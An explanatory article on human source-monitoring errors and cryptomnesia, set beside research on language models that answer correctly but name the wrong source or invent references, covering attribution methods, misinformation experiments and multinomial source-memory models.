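# Source-monitoring errors and cryptomnesia in people, compared with language models that misname their sources

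## Remembering a fact and remembering its source

Source memory is memory for where, when, how or from whom a person learned something. Psychologists contrast it with item memory, which is memory for the fact, word or idea itself. People often remember an item but forget its source or attribute it to the wrong one. Source monitoring is the set of processes by which people attribute memories to sources. Cryptomnesia is a failure of source monitoring in which someone produces a remembered idea believing it is new.

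Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to make a similar error. A model can answer a question correctly and then name a source that had nothing to do with the answer. Whether the psychology of human memory also applies to models depends largely on what counts as a "source". The word covers several things, and a person or a model can get one of them right while getting another wrong.

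### Item and source, semantic and episodic

Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the everyday example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. Suppose Tom tells Anna over lunch in March that a new restaurant by the station is good and closes on Mondays. In June, Anna still remembers that it closes on Mondays, which is item memory. Remembering that Tom told her at lunch in March would be source memory. If she lacks that, she may well pass the tip on to Tom.

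In a laboratory test of source memory, participants usually answer two questions about each word they have studied: is it old or new, and did it come from source A or source B (say, the top or the bottom of the screen)? A fairly vague memory is enough for the old-or-new question, but the source question requires more complete information, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. Poor attention during learning also harms source memory more than item recognition, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. So if Anna was reading the menu while Tom talked, she may remember the fact about Mondays but not that Tom told her.

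A second, older division, proposed by the psychologist Endel Tulving in 1972, separates semantic memory from episodic memory. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* quotes his description of episodic memory as concerning "temporally dated episodes or events" and of semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus", meaning organised knowledge of words, concepts and the relations among them. Semantic memory later came to include general facts about the world. Anna's memory of the lunch is episodic, while her knowledge of the closing day, which she can use without thinking of any particular occasion, is semantic.

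The two divisions overlap but are not the same. Source memory mostly draws on episodic memory, since Anna would identify Tom as her source by remembering the lunch. But item memory in old-or-new experiments is episodic too, because participants judge whether a word appeared on a list a few minutes earlier. And Anna could know as a plain fact that Tom was her source, without remembering anything about the lunch, for instance because he reminded her last week.

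Researchers still dispute how deep the split between semantic and episodic memory goes. Evidence from patients favours the split. Early Alzheimer's disease typically damages episodic memory and spares general knowledge until later, and semantic dementia does roughly the reverse. Brain imaging has given the split less support. In *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026) had 40 people recall which brand name went with which logo, sometimes from real-world knowledge and sometimes from pairings they had just studied. In the brain networks chosen in advance, the data were about 13 times more likely if successful recall worked the same way in both tasks than if it differed. This result doesn't overturn the patient evidence, but it makes two cleanly separate stores less plausible.

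Addis and Szpunar (2024) add in *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* that the brain does not seem to record the date of an event. People infer the time from the contents of the memory and from other things they know. For example, someone might remember that there was snow on the ground and that Tom had just changed jobs, and conclude that it must have been March. Human memory therefore does not attach a source label to every memory, and it would be unfair to fault language models for lacking such labels.

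### How a language model comes to know something

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training consists of showing it real text and adjusting the weights so that the tokens which actually came next become more probable. For a document of T tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is the average surprise:

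L = −(1/T) × the sum, over every position t, of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Each training step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

new weights = old weights − (a small step size) × (the gradient of L)

In practice, each training step averages over many documents. If one of them is a web page with the sentence "The restaurant by the station closes on Mondays", the step makes "Mondays" slightly more probable after similar words. The next step changes the same weights again for other pages. Training doesn't store the page as a separate record or track which page changed which weight. Models can recite some passages word for word, but they produce these from the same shared weights.

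The scale of training makes a simple trail from fact to document even less likely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages, a modest scale by current standards. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a single fact, such as Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, may appear in dozens of differently worded articles. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during training and found that models both learn and forget them, in a pattern that the frequency of the fact alone does not explain. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) write that models are "often oblivious" to the sources of what they know, and that the standard way of training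 them neglects attribution.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. It can also get answers from its context window, the text it can read while it answers, including the conversation so far. Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to more than a million, according to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), so a whole book can fit. Material in the window stays there as text that the model consults as it answers. Getting the same material into the weights takes further training, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains. Similarly, Anna can answer from memory or with the restaurant's website open on her phone.

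Even when a document is in the context window, the model's answer may not come from it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text, which can conflict with what they learned in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* cites recent studies in which models tend to rely on the supplied text over their internal knowledge. Presumably both happen, depending on the model and the task.

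### Causal, supporting and named sources

The causal source of a person's belief is the experience without which they would not hold it. For a model's answer, it is the training documents without which the model would not give that answer. A supporting source is any document that states the fact, whether or not the person or model learned it there. The named source is whatever the person or model gives when asked where the fact came from.

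Anna correctly remembers that the restaurant closes on Mondays. She learned this from Tom's remark at lunch, which is the causal source. The restaurant's website is a supporting source because it lists the opening hours, although Anna has never looked at it. When her sister asks how she knows, Anna says she read it in the local paper, which is the named source.

The same can happen with a model. Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, a Dutch poet. The training passage that their method ranked as most influential for the answer "Dutch" gave his birthplace as Amsterdam but did not mention his language. An encyclopedia entry on his Dutch verse would be a supporting source. If a user asked for a reference, the model might well offer a third source, such as a history of Dutch literature.

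In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish supporting sources, which they call "corroborative", from causal sources, which they call "contributive". Supporting sources don't depend on which model gave the answer. If another model produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it, including documents that neither model had trained on. Causal sources are specific to one model and its training data.

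Their counterfactual test for a causal source compares a model's answer to a question with the answer it gives after being retrained from the start without one document, s. If the original claim no longer follows from the new answer, s was a causal source. For example, if the original answer to a question about the moon's diameter was 3,475 kilometres and the retrained model answers 3,475,000 metres, the answer has not changed. If the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", it has, and s counts as a cause. A finer version compares how probable the original answer is under the two models, which can detect a contribution too small to alter the wording.

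For Anna, the question is whether she would know about the Mondays if Tom had cancelled lunch. This test fails if her mother told her the same thing in April. Anna would still believe it without either one of those conversations, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither was a cause. The problem is worse for Marie Curie's birthplace, which dozens of documents state. The obvious fix is to remove documents in groups. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted errors, such as Italy swapped for Canada. It removed the ten training examples that each method ranked as most responsible, retrained the model, and checked how often the error still appeared.

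Removing every sentence that states a fact from a model's training text may not stop the model from learning it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that removed all sentences containing both the subject and object of a fact from a model's Persian training text. The model still got many of those facts right in Persian. The proposed explanation is that it connected the subject and object using separate sentences in the same document, though it also had English knowledge to draw on.

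Retraining a large model without a given passage takes far too much computation to do for each answer. Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a candidate passage and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52% on average. Passages picked by their influence method, many of which did not state the fact, raised it by 0.90%. Adding a passage at the end is not the same as leaving it out from the beginning, and if the model learned a fact early, its probability may have little room to rise. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answer simply comes from the documents that state it.

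Named sources can also differ from the other two. This is easiest to see with a document in the context window, because the counterfactual test only requires asking the question again without the document. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports this kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions that came with passages. The model named the passage as its source in 98% of the cases where the passage had influenced the answer, and in 65% of the cases where it had not. Special training lowered the second figure to between 21% and 38%, and also lowered the first slightly.

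The source a model names also need not depend on which source supports its answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models questions such as the capital of France. With an irrelevant document in the context window, the models answered "Paris" and reported their own knowledge as the source. The experimenters then replaced that document with one stating that the capital of France is Paris before asking where the answer had come from. None of the models switched to naming the document as the source, although all of them could quote it. Replacing the internal state left over from answering the question did change the report. The dialogues were short and templated, and the models could choose only between "document" and "knowledge", so the result does not extend to the much harder task of naming a training document.

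### When the fact is right and the source is wrong

An answer and the source given for it can each be right or wrong. In the earlier example of Anna, Tom is the correct source.

| | Named source right | Named source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact right** | "It closes on Mondays, Tom told me." | "It closes on Mondays, I read it in the paper." |
| **Fact wrong** | "It closes on Tuesdays, Tom told me." (Tom had misread the sign.) | "It closes on Tuesdays, I read it in the paper." |

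The top right cell, where Anna gets the day right and the origin wrong, is the one that matters for source monitoring. She remembers the fact but not where it came from. If she got both wrong, her memory might just be poor.

The cell an answer belongs in depends on which sense of "source" is meant. If the local paper did print the opening hours, Anna's answer names a valid supporting source but the wrong causal one. The same applies to a model that cites a real encyclopedia article for a correct fact. The citation lets a reader check the fact, but it may not show which document the model learned it from.

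Source monitoring can also fail in ways the table does not separate. Anna might say "I just know it" because no source comes to mind, which is source amnesia. She might name the paper with some confidence, which is source misattribution. Or suppose Tom had also suggested the restaurant for her sister's birthday, and in June Anna announces the plan as her own idea. This is cryptomnesia, and it is harder to catch because Anna does not notice that there is a source to look for, and perhaps nobody thinks to ask. A model can similarly decline to name a source, name the wrong one, or present an existing result without credit. The last resembles cryptomnesia only outwardly, since cryptomnesia involves believing that the idea is new, and a missing credit does not establish that a model has any such belief.

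Misnaming a real source is also different from inventing one. Anna's local paper exists, even if it never mentioned the restaurant, but a model asked for a reference can write out an author, title and year that belong to no publication. An invented source cannot be causal or supporting, and a catalogue search is enough to expose it. If a real document doesn't support the claim, someone has to read it to find that out. If it does support the claim but played no part in the model's learning it, the document will pass both checks, and only something like the counterfactual test would catch the error. The standard laboratory test with people leaves no room for invention, because the participant chooses between source A and source B.

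## How people work out where a memory came from

When her sister asks how she knows that the restaurant closes on Mondays, Anna has to work out the answer from whatever comes to mind along with the fact. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue that memories carry no source label and that people infer the source from a memory's qualities. This is the central claim of the source monitoring framework, which is still the dominant account of source memory. The same process produces right and wrong answers, so a person whose memory works normally can still name the wrong source.

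### From reality monitoring to source monitoring

The framework grew out of narrower research, from the 1950s to the early 1980s, that repeatedly found that people add things to what they remember. Johnson and Mitchell describe several of these experiments in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*. People who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. People who heard "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" sometimes remembered hearing "needle", presumably because they had thought of the word while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. People who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books, though there were none, and forgot a skull that was in the room.

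In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Marcia Johnson recalls being bothered by the question of what "keeps us from careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication" if people fill in as freely as these findings suggest. She and Carol Raye named the processes by which people tell real events from imagined ones reality monitoring, and published their theory of it in 1981. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about time and place than memories of imagined events, which tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them, such as the effort of forming an image. These differences hold only on average, but people can use them to tell the two kinds of memory apart.

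If people rely on this difference, making an imagined event more like a perceived one should cause mistakes. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, describes two early experiments by Johnson's group that fit this prediction. In one, people saw pictures two, five or eight times, imagined them two, five or eight times, and then estimated how often they had seen each. People with good visual imagery were worse at telling what they had seen from what they had imagined. In the other, people imagined words in their own voice or in another speaker's, and later had to pick out the words that the speaker had actually said. They did worse after imagining the speaker's voice.

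The 1993 framework applied the same reasoning to any set of sources, such as a friend and a newspaper, or two friends. By this reasoning, people should find it easier to tell a word they produced from one they heard than to tell apart two words that both came from outside, because the first two memories differ in more ways. Bornstein and LeCompte (1995), in *A comparison of item and source forgetting*, tested this with 66 students, who heard some words, read others on a screen and filled in missing letters to complete the rest. The students were better at telling completed words from supplied ones than at telling heard words from read ones. But completing a word takes more time and effort than hearing it, so part of the advantage may come from the completed words being more memorable.

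### What the memory offers as evidence

The framework lists several kinds of cue. The table shows what each might look like for Anna.

| Cue | What might come to mind | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual detail | The sound of Tom's voice, or the look of printed words | She heard it, or she read it |
| Place and time | A café table, snow outside | An occasion in late winter |
| Emotion | Annoyance that Tom was late again | A meeting with Tom |
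| Meaning | A remark that the dumplings are worth the wait | Someone who had eaten there |
| Traces of her own mental effort | Puzzling over dark windows on two Mondays running | She inferred it herself |

None of these is conclusive. Johnson and Mitchell point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a rule like "vivid means real" will sometimes fail.

People also use the absence of a detail as evidence of where a memory came from. In the experiments of *Monitoring false recognition with criterial recollection* (2004), people studied items as red words, pictures or both, then took memory tests in which every item appeared as a black word. They made fewer false claims when asked whether they recollected a picture than when asked whether they recollected a red word. This held whether the pictures were more or less familiar than the words. People apparently expect a picture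 to leave a detailed memory, so when no detail comes to mind, they conclude that there was no picture. The same expectation also led them into source errors, which the researchers call an "it-had-to-be-a-word" effect. The strength or familiarity of the memories does not easily explain these results, which look much more like reasoning from evidence, even if nobody reasons it out in words.

The evidence people use to judge where a memory came from can also belong to a different memory. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, report three studies in which people saw some objects and imagined others. People were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. The more lookalikes they had seen, the more often they made this mistake.

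People weigh these cues in two ways. Usually they judge quickly, because the memory feels like something Tom said. Sometimes they judge more slowly and deliberately, looking for further memories and checking whether the answer makes sense. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People tend to check this carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. When no useful cue comes to mind, they can still guess the source. *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) describes source guessing as an educated guess based on what the person already knows about the sources.

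### One question, answered rightly and wrongly

Suppose Anna's sister asks her in June how she knows about the Mondays. In the version that ends well, the judgement goes roughly like this:

1. The closing day comes to mind together with other things: Tom's voice, the café, his complaint that he had walked there on a Monday for nothing.
2. Anna compares these with what she expects from different sources. Conversations usually leave a voice and a face, and articles leave the look of a page.
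3. The match with a conversation is good, and not much hangs on the answer, so she says that Tom told her.

All this takes perhaps a second, and Anna would not describe it as a judgement at all.

In a variation of this example, Anna was reading the café's menu while Tom talked. In June she remembers the closing day and a faint image of small print, but not his voice. She expects such an image from things she has read, and for years she read the restaurant page of the local paper most weeks. The match is good enough for a casual question, so she says she read it in the paper.

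Anna has followed the same steps and applied the same standards as before. Even her image of print is a real memory, although it comes from the menu. She might have caught the error by checking more slowly, for example if she had remembered that the paper dropped its restaurant page in January. But ruling out the paper would not be enough for her to identify Tom as the source. She might well end up saying that she doesn't know.

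### Eyewitnesses and the misinformation effect

The best-known test of these ideas comes from research on witnesses. In 1975 Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the film contained no barn. A week later, these people were more likely than the others to say they had seen one. This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which people who receive misleading information after an event later report it as part of the event.

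Nuest reviews the dispute over what causes the misinformation effect. Loftus first proposed that the new information overwrites the old. McCloskey and Zaragoza challenged this in 1985. In their experiment, people saw a hammer, then read about a screwdriver, and at the test had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the screwdriver had overwritten the hammer, the misled group should have done worse than people who had read nothing misleading, but it did not. McCloskey and Zaragoza attributed the usual effect to guessing, habits of answering and a wish to give the experimenter the expected answer.

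The source monitoring explanation of the misinformation effect is that people remember both the event and the later information, but credit the later information to the event. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) tested this by changing only the memory test. Everyone looked at a picture of a scene and then read a description of it, which was accurate for half of them and mentioned objects that were not in the picture for the other half. In an unexpected memory test, half of each group answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The rest said whether they had come across it in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misled group claimed to have seen objects they had only read about when they took the yes-or-no test, but the misinformation effect disappeared with the source test.

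People in the yes-or-no group may have known that they had only read about an object, and said yes because they took the text to be a true account of the picture. To address this possibility, Lindsay and Johnson ran a second experiment in which they asked whether people remembered *seeing* each object. They also removed instructions that might have warned the other group that some objects were only in the text, and they got the same result.

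Both experiments tested people straight away, while the text was fresh, so Nuest repeated the second one with a week's delay. The source test still prevented the misinformation effect. People with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also easier to mislead, as reality monitoring would predict if they had turned the text into images. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* also found a misinformation effect on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test, in 128 older people.

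These results count against the overwriting account, because if the text had changed the memory of the picture, a different question at the end should not have corrected the error. They are weaker evidence about how the source test helps. It may make people consult cues that they otherwise ignore, as the framework proposes. But people could also infer from the option "only in the text" that some objects appeared only there, even without a warning in the instructions. Some misled answers may not be memory errors at all, an objection Polczyk makes in *The “memory” misinformation effect may not be caused by memory failures*. A witness can remember a scene correctly and still defer to a written account that contradicts it.

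### Recalling more and placing it worse

Asking people where a memory came from doesn't always prevent source errors, because earlier attempts to recall it may already have confused them. In the three experiments of *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004), people saw some pictures and imagined others, then tried several times to recall them all before taking a source test. They recalled more items with each attempt, but they also made more source errors, calling imagined items "seen". These errors were especially common when people had earlier been asked to recall only the items, without considering whether they had seen or imagined them.

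Guessing does not explain these errors well, since they also appeared when people were free to leave items out. One long period of recall had a similar effect to separate attempts. The framework offers a plausible explanation: people may picture an imagined item again each time they recall it, which adds the kind of visual detail they expect from things they have seen. Thinking hard about an event is therefore not a safe way to recover its source unless the person also thinks about the source.

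### Remembering what a chatbot contributed

Most of these experiments used word lists and simple pictures. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) studied a more everyday task, with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each person produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences, and for the rest they used a chatbot and pasted in its words. This gave four combinations, including chatbot ideas that people wrote up themselves and their own ideas that the chatbot wrote up.

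About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. Fewer than one in ten had guessed there would be a memory test. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They recognised 87% of the old sentences. Naming the source was harder, particularly for the ideas. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers about where the idea came from.

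| | Sentence written alone | Sentence written with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Idea thought of alone** | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| **Idea from chatbot** | 37.7% | 79.3% |

When people wrote a sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they correctly attributed the idea only 37.7% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%, so forgetting alone does not explain the result. About 62% of the time, people said the chatbot's idea was their own. Who had written the sentence affected whether people claimed an idea about as much as who had supplied the idea. Each shifted the answers by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points.

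Under the framework, a natural explanation is that writing a sentence about an idea leaves traces of mental effort, which a week later are easy to mistake for the effort of having thought of the idea. Participants may instead have judged who wrote the sentence and given the same answer for the idea. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said they had used writing style as a clue.

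Zindulka and colleagues reply that people trying to spot AI-written text usually score between 50% and 55%, while their participants correctly identified the origin of the sentences roughly 80% to 90% of the time, so memory must have contributed. The comparison is not quite fair, because recognising one's own prose, including its British or American spelling, is probably easier than telling a machine's prose from a stranger's. Still, style alone does not easily explain why the origin of the idea mattered as much as it did, since the test never showed the idea itself.

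The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimated that people had a 39% chance of remembering the source of an idea they recognised, and a 62% chance for a sentence. When people had forgotten the source, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences, so they tended to claim the ideas as their own but not the sentences.

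People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had identified a source correctly. When they had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, their average confidence about its origin was 80 out of 100, and it was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end of the experiment, they overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The experiment used one chatbot, short texts and a single delay, so the exact figures may not apply to someone drafting a report over several weeks.

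### Is the source sometimes just remembered?

One objection is that people don't usually experience this as inference. Often Anna seems to simply remember Tom saying it, without weighing anything. Some rival theories accept this description. The University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* contrasts the source monitoring account with fuzzy-trace theory, in which people remember the origin of an experience as a separate aspect of it, and this memory fades. A source error would then come from losing that memory rather than from poor judgement.

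There is good evidence that people store specific details about a source, including some they fail to recall when asked. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, had 146 people listen to words from two speakers. In the first test, people saw each word in writing and had to say who had spoken it. In the second, they heard each word from both speakers and chose between them. They did better on the second test, especially when the two voices were similar. Hearing each word twice during learning improved results only on the second test. So people had kept information about the voices that they did not recall from the written words.

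Defenders of the framework can accept all of this, because they claim that people infer sources from stored details, and a voice is a perceptual detail. Even when Anna seems to hear Tom say it, she still has to judge that she is remembering a conversation rather than a dream or something she imagined afterwards. Usually this judgment is so easy that she doesn't notice making it.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but if a clear memory of Tom's voice counts as a cue, most experiments may not be able to distinguish recalling the source directly from inferring it from a very good cue. The disagreement matters only when the cues are weak or misleading. In those cases the inference account does better, because it can explain why people who expect to remember pictures in detail make "it had to be a word" errors, and why people call an imagined object real when it resembles a real one. Fading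 source memories alone would not explain either result.

### Could the framework explain anything?

A more serious worry is that a theory with this many cues can explain any result after the fact. In their review of earlier research for the chatbot experiment, Zindulka and colleagues note that people tend to take fluent text for their own, and suggest that fluent language models might therefore produce strong illusions of authorship. For the sentences, however, participants' guesses leaned towards the AI. In their discussion, the researchers explain that people may associate fluent sentences with a chatbot. Both explanations are reasonable and fit the framework. But if fluency can point to either oneself or the machine, depending on how the data came out, neither result was much of a test of the framework.

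In a separate experiment with 48 students, Bornstein and LeCompte predicted that people would forget a word more slowly than they forgot which of two voices had spoken it. An earlier study had found this pattern, with the ratio of source errors to item errors rising from 2.3 to 3.2 over a week. Bornstein and LeCompte found no difference in the rate of forgetting. This counted against their prediction but was little evidence against the framework, which does not specify how fast each kind of detail fades.

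The best reply is that researchers made some predictions before seeing the results, specifying which cue people would use and how it would influence them. One was that people would have an advantage in telling their own words from supplied ones, although effort complicates this finding. Another was that asking eyewitnesses about the source of their memories would reduce their mistakes. Lindsay and Johnson could easily have found that the misled group made just as many. The framework is much less convincing when researchers choose the cue after seeing the results.

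Two kinds of finding would count against the idea that people work out a memory's source from the qualities of the memory. The first would be that people could name sources well above the level of guessing when no detail of the original occasion was available to them, even after the experimenter tried to bring such details back. That would suggest that the memory includes something like a stored label. The second would be that changing the cues made no difference, even though people remembered the items equally well in each case. For example, people might confuse two similar voices no more often than two very different ones, or make no extra errors about imagined objects that resembled real ones. A single failure might only mean that people were using some other cue, but repeated failures with cues that researchers had named and measured beforehand would largely refute the idea.

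## Measuring source memory apart from fact memory

To show that people name sources better than they could by guessing, researchers need to know how people guess, which they cannot tell from the share of correct answers. In a test with two sources, someone may correctly answer "A" because they remember the source, or because they recognise the item and guess its source. They may also not recognise the item, and guess both that it is old and that it came from A.

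A common remedy is to count only the items that people called old. But Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) point out in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* that recognition and guessing still affect this score. In *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, Batchelder and Riefer (1990) proposed a more thorough solution, a family of models that use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each ability separately.

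### The multinomial model

In simplified form, the model has four probabilities:

- D: the person recognises an item.
- d: they remember the source of an item they recognise.
- b: they call an item old although they don't recognise it.
- g: they guess source A when they don't remember the source.

The chance that they answer "A" for an item from source A is then:

P(says A, given an item from A) = D·d + D(1−d)·g + (1−D)·b·g

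The three terms cover remembering the source, recognising the item but guessing its source, and guessing both. The chance of a correct "B" answer to an item from B is given by the same expression with 1−g in place of g.

Suppose a psychologist has Tom and Anna's mother each read 250 restaurant tips to Anna, and later tests her on all 500 mixed with 250 new ones. Tom is the one who usually talks about restaurants, so when Anna doesn't remember who read a tip, she guesses Tom 70% of the time (g = 0.7). Her answers to Tom's tips come about as follows:

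1. She recognises 200 of the 250 (D = 0.8).
2. For 100 of those 200, she remembers that Tom read them (d = 0.5).
3. She guesses the source of the other 100, and says "Tom" for 70.
4. She calls 20 of the 50 unrecognised tips old anyway (b = 0.4), and says "Tom" for 14.

Anna correctly names the source of 184 of Tom's tips (73.6%) and 136 of her mother's (54.4%). Her source memory is equally good for both, since she remembers the source of 100 tips from each. The scores differ because her guesses add 84 correct answers for Tom's tips but only 36 for her mother's.

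If Anna had no source memory (d = 0), she would score 61.6% on Tom's tips and 26.4% on her mother's. A researcher who looked only at Tom's tips might think she remembered their source fairly well.

Counting only the tips that Anna called old doesn't solve the problem. If she had no source memory, she would score 70% on Tom's tips and 30% on her mother's. The average, 50%, correctly indicates guessing, but it still depends on how many tips she recognises. With d = 0.5 and 80% of the tips recognised, the average is 73%. If she recognised only half the tips, it would fall to 68%, even though she remembered the source of recognised tips just as often.

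Researchers don't know the four probabilities in advance, so they work backwards from a table of answers like this one:

| | Says "Tom" | Says "mother" | Says "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tom's tips** | 184 | 36 | 30 |
| **Mother's tips** | 84 | 136 | 30 |
| **New tips** | 14 | 6 | 230 |

Anna called 220 of every 250 old tips old, but also 20 of the 250 new ones. The difference, 200 out of 250, gives D = 0.8. That leaves 50 new tips that she did not recognise as new, and she called 20 of them old, so b = 0.4. She attributed 14 of those 20 to Tom, so g = 0.7. Out of every 250 tips from each person, she said "Tom" for 100 more of Tom's tips than of her mother's. This difference gives D·d = 100/250 = 0.4, so d = 0.5.

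This calculation uses a refinement that Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder introduced in 1996, in which people can recognise a new item as new instead of always guessing. Researchers usually assume that people do this as reliably as they recognise old items, because otherwise the model has too many unknowns to estimate from the data. In the fuller version, people can also guess differently about the source of recognised and unrecognised items.

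### When the expected source scores higher

Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, had students memorise which room each of 64 objects was in. Half the objects were in an expected room, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom, and half in an unexpected one, such as shampoo in the kitchen. In a group of 60 students who received no special information, 59% of answers were correct for objects in the expected room and 51% for objects in the unexpected room. Among objects the students called old, the figures were 78% and 71%.

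The model estimated d at 0.27 for expected rooms and 0.63 for unexpected ones, although on either score people seem to remember expected sources better. In the model, the raw score is higher for expected rooms because students who didn't remember the room guessed the expected one about 65% of the time. They showed the same preference with new objects, which they wrongly called old 207 times and placed in the expected room in 137 of those cases.

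While studying, 55 of the 60 students predicted the opposite, rating themselves on average more likely to remember expected rooms than unexpected ones. A second group of 60 first heard a seven-minute explanation of why this is mistaken, and 40 of them still made the same prediction.

### What people guess

When people guess a source, they draw on what they expect each source to say and how often they think each source occurred. Wulff describes experiments in which a young and an old speaker present statements such as "I rarely get sick" and "I go to church every Sunday". Each speaker presents equal numbers of statements that suit the young and the old, so stereotypes don't help people identify the speaker.

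Participants who learned the speakers' ages only at the test guessed by stereotype. Younger participants who knew the ages from the start mostly guessed in line with the even split they had seen. This fits the probability-matching account, according to which people use the frequencies they have observed if they noticed them, and general expectations otherwise. Younger adults matched the split equally well while monitoring a series of tones during the test, so matching seems to take little effort. People aged 61 to 80 relied more on stereotypes, even when they had known the ages from the start.

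*Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews research suggesting that these frequencies affect guessing but not source memory itself. Outside the laboratory, guessing by expectation is often sensible. If Tom is the source of most of Anna's restaurant news, she will usually be right to guess him. A high score may therefore require very little memory. Tests of language models' citations have the same problem when a model can guess a document's title from the question.

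In another of Wulff's experiments, people heard statements from a doctor, a lawyer and an unnamed third person. When they recognised a statement but had forgotten who made it, they guessed according to how often each speaker had made statements of that kind. They relied on the speakers' professions instead when they had to name a speaker for a new statement.

This is a problem for the result about kitchens and bathrooms, because Schaper and Bayen assumed that students guessed the same way about recognised and unrecognised objects. If the students instead guessed evenly between the rooms for objects they recognised, the same answers, pooled across students, would put d at roughly 0.6 for expected rooms and 0.55 for unexpected ones, and the advantage for unexpected rooms would disappear. Earlier studies have found either that advantage or no difference. The safer conclusion is that raw scores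 make memory for expected sources look better than it is.

### Better recognition without better source memory

If item and source memory are partly separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other, a result psychologists call a dissociation. In *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, Chiu, Tseng and colleagues (2016) tested 80 psychiatric inpatients in Taiwan with sentences such as "Postmen deliver letters". The patients repeated some sentences after the experimenter. For others, they heard only the first character of the subject, with taps on the table to show its length, and had to supply the rest.

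Patients later recognised 88% of the sentences they had completed but only 65% of those they had repeated. Their source judgements were about equally accurate, at 82% and 84%. Producing a word seems to have helped them remember the sentence without helping them remember who had supplied the word.

However, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argue in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* that guessing habits can distort comparisons of raw scores like these. If the patients guessed each source equally often when unsure, they remembered the source at similar rates, for about 64% of the completed sentences they called old and 68% of the repeated ones. But if they guessed "the experimenter" 70% of the time, the same scores would imply 74% and 47%. The similar raw scores could therefore hide a large difference in source memory.

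Another result from the same patients is harder to explain by guessing. Those with more severe hallucinations, delusions and related symptoms were worse at identifying words they had produced themselves (a correlation of −0.32), but no worse at recognising the sentences. They did no better on the words the experimenter supplied (−0.03), though they should have if the symptoms merely made them more inclined to answer "the experimenter". The sample was small and most patients were on medication, so this is suggestive at best.

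### Confidence in the wrong source

As in the chatbot experiment, people can be very sure of a source and still be wrong. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, tested whether a stronger memory for an item makes people surer of its source. In their second experiment, 34 students studied words, each with a picture of a face or a scene. They then practised recalling half of the words from their first letters, without the pictures.

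The practice raised recognition from 75% to 93% but had no reliable effect on how well students remembered which picture went with a word. It did make them more confident in their choice of picture, especially when they chose the wrong one. They gave the highest confidence rating to 40% of wrong choices for practised words and 29% for the other words. For correct choices, the figures were 59% and 55%.

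Students also judged the source of new words that they had mistaken for old ones, although these words had never appeared with any picture. When they were certain that such a word was old, they gave their source judgment the highest confidence rating 48% of the time, compared with 11% when they were less certain.

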